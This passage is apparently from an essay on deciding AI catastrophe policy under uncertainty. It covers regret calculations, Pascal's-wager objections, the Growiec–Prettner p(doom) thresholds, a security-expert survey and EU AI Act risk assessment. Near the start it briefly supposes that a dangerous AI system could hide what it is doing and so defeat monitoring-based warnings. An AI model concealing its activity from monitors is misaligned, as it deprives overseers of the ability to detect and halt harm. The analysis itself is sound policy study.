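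Planners can often do better by adding an option that adapts to new evidence. Suppose the government buys the safeguards and also spends 0.5 on monitoring, with an agreement to halt if certain warning signs appear. Suppose also that the signs appear in time in 80% of cases if the true risk is 50%, and appear falsely in 5% of cases if it is 0.1%. The plan's expected cost is then 18 at a true risk of 50% and about 1.5 at 0.1%, which gives regrets of 3 and about 1.4. Both are far below the regret of 9.91 for an immediate halt. The gain depends on the warning coming early enough for a halt to work as well as it would today. If a dangerous system can hide what it is doing, the 80% is too optimistic.

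### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

In the invented case, the cost of catastrophe was 100. If it is 10,000 instead, the break-even probability for safeguards falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the halt becomes the best option above about 0.24%. The choice of cost therefore influences the decision as much as the probability estimate does.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because unbelievers risk an eternity in hell. Some people see human extinction as a similarly vast loss, since it would prevent all the lives that might follow. If the loss is that large, any probability above zero seems to make prevention everyone's top priority, even if someone made the number up.

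If the survival of humanity has infinite value, then a 1% chance of survival and a 99% chance both have infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Arguments from finite but enormous stakes are harder to dismiss. One reply is that any side can propose a tiny probability without evidence. If somebody says there is a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will destroy humanity, somebody else can say there is a one-in-a-billion chance that halting AI will do so, by leaving people without a defence against some future plague. With no evidence about either, nobody can tell whether the enormous stakes favour halting AI or continuing.

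Ignoring all small probabilities would be a mistake too. An airline that ignored every fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash would lose aircraft regularly over millions of flights. Those probabilities deserve attention because engineers have evidence for them and the flights are repeated.

The objection has less force at 5% than at one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means about eight expected deaths among people alive today, so an argument for spending heavily to prevent it has to count people who don't yet exist. A 5% chance means 410 million expected deaths, which gives even somebody who puts no weight on future generations ample reason to care.

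Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this reply. They write that even without counting future generations, the expected cost of a 1% risk is so high that it would imply enormous spending and might justify stopping AI development, and that such steps would be unwise on so little evidence. This argument does not rely on Pascal, because 1% is not tiny. They object that nobody can justify the figure. In the invented case, though, a government at 1% should be indifferent between safeguards and doing nothing, and nowhere near a halt. A 1% risk justifies drastic measures only if the stakes are much larger than 100 or the measures cost much less than 10, and a critic can challenge those figures as well as the probability.

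A supporter of drastic action can't answer the objection just by replacing one in a billion with 1%. Thorstad criticises this move. The new probability is ten million times higher, so it needs correspondingly better evidence.

### Policies that help whatever the risk

For governments that don't trust any of the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". One candidate is protecting models against theft, which also protects trade secrets. Another is watching for new diseases, which is useful whether or not AI helped to create them.

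In the invented case, safeguards fail this test. If the risk is negligible, the government spends 0.5 and gets almost nothing for it. The safeguards would pass if they also brought at least 0.5 in other benefits, such as fewer ordinary software failures, and then there would be no reason to argue about *p* before adopting them. But the test is too strict as a general rule, because it rejects any measure that isn't worthwhile under the lowest estimate. By the same standard, nobody would buy fire insurance, since it isn't worth its price if the house has a negligible chance of burning down.

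The reader who replied that policies should also help if the risk is high wanted the same test applied to high estimates. Safeguards pass easily, cutting the expected loss from 50 to 25.5 when the risk is 50%, but the halt would cut it to 15. Helping is a weak standard when the risk is high, since a policy can be much better than nothing and still leave most of the danger in place.

The two tests together help a government decide where to begin, because it could adopt every policy that passes both before resolving any dispute about probabilities. For each remaining policy, it would have to judge whether the risk is above or below a break-even point, and an argument that the policy is worthwhile "even if the risk is negligible" doesn't help with that.

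### Where thresholds come from

A risk threshold is the highest probability of harm that somebody will accept in return for a benefit. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) try to calculate one for AI. They imagine a benevolent planner who can choose between ordinary economic growth of 1.75% a year and AI that raises growth to 30% a year but may kill everyone at once. The planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year. The threshold is the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

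In Growiec and Prettner's model, the highest risk the planner accepts depends mostly on risk aversion, which also determines how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, and the planner accepts a risk of up to about 45%. With 1.5, which they consider realistic, well-being has a ceiling. People today are already close to it, so even very large growth adds little, and the planner accepts at most 0.28%. With 2, the maximum is about 0.001%. These thresholds differ by as much as many published p(doom) figures do, so two people with the same p(doom) could disagree about whether to build the technology.

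The model also assumes, less visibly, that well-being is zero both after death and at a minimum level of consumption. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If they consumed only 20 times the minimum, reworking the formula for a risk aversion of 1.5 gives a threshold of about 14%, which is 50 times the published 0.28%. Nobody can observe the level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death, so the published threshold is much less precise than it looks.

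Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, since consumption growing at 30% a year would be back to today's level in about seven years.

From such results they conclude that the world underinvests enormously in AI safety. Their calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk, so it supports the claim that safety would be worth a great deal, but not that more spending would buy it. By the same formula, a programme that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth about a fifth of consumption. That is still a vast sum, but justifying any particular budget requires an estimate of how far the money would lower the risk.

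Surveys usually ask people how probable a catastrophe is, but not what probability they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts taken between April and July 2026, asked both questions. It defined a catastrophe as AI causing at least 10 million deaths, and 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of that by 2050. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the probability at or above the level they considered acceptable. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes that level as the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

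The 61% is better evidence of the respondents' views on policy than their probabilities alone would be. Since only 40% gave a figure of 5% or more, at least about a fifth of the respondents must have set a threshold below 5% and judged that the risk had already reached it. But someone who judges the risk too high doesn't necessarily want the United States to give up its lead. If China would build the same systems anyway, giving up the lead might not reduce the risk, and could increase it. The institute would have needed to ask what the risk would be under each policy.

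The survey also counted people whose estimate exactly equalled their threshold, which probably happened often because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. The 10 million deaths are about 0.12% of humanity, so the 61% is not a finding about extinction.

Lawmakers must also decide what to do when a probability is itself uncertain. The EU's AI Act defines risk by how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a cautious regulator could use the upper end of an uncertain probability and accept that it will often overestimate the risk. A regulator who wanted to avoid unnecessary rules could use the lower end. In the invented case, where estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, a regulator using the upper end would call for a halt, and one using the lower end would do nothing.

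Even the choice of event can change the answer. A harm with a one-in-a-billion chance in any one conversation sounds negligible, but if people have a billion conversations a day with the system, it will happen about once a day. Companies carry out some of the Act's risk assessments themselves, and Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could pick whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower category, which they call "risk hacking". For example, a company that counts only harms it has already recorded will report a probability of zero for anything that hasn't happened yet, and has a reason to record as little as possible.

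They also object that multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme harm count as a minor risk when its probability is very low. They read the Act as implying that regulators should consider severity first and probability second. Under that approach, nobody could dismiss AI catastrophe just because the first probability estimate was low. But a regulator who then found good reasons to put the probability at one in a billion could still set the matter aside, so the approach wouldn't commit anyone to Pascal's conclusion.

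Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations, so they can see whether a decision depends on which end of the range they use. When it does, the company shouldn't make that choice, because using the lower end would save it the cost of the safeguards while the public bears most of the extra risk.
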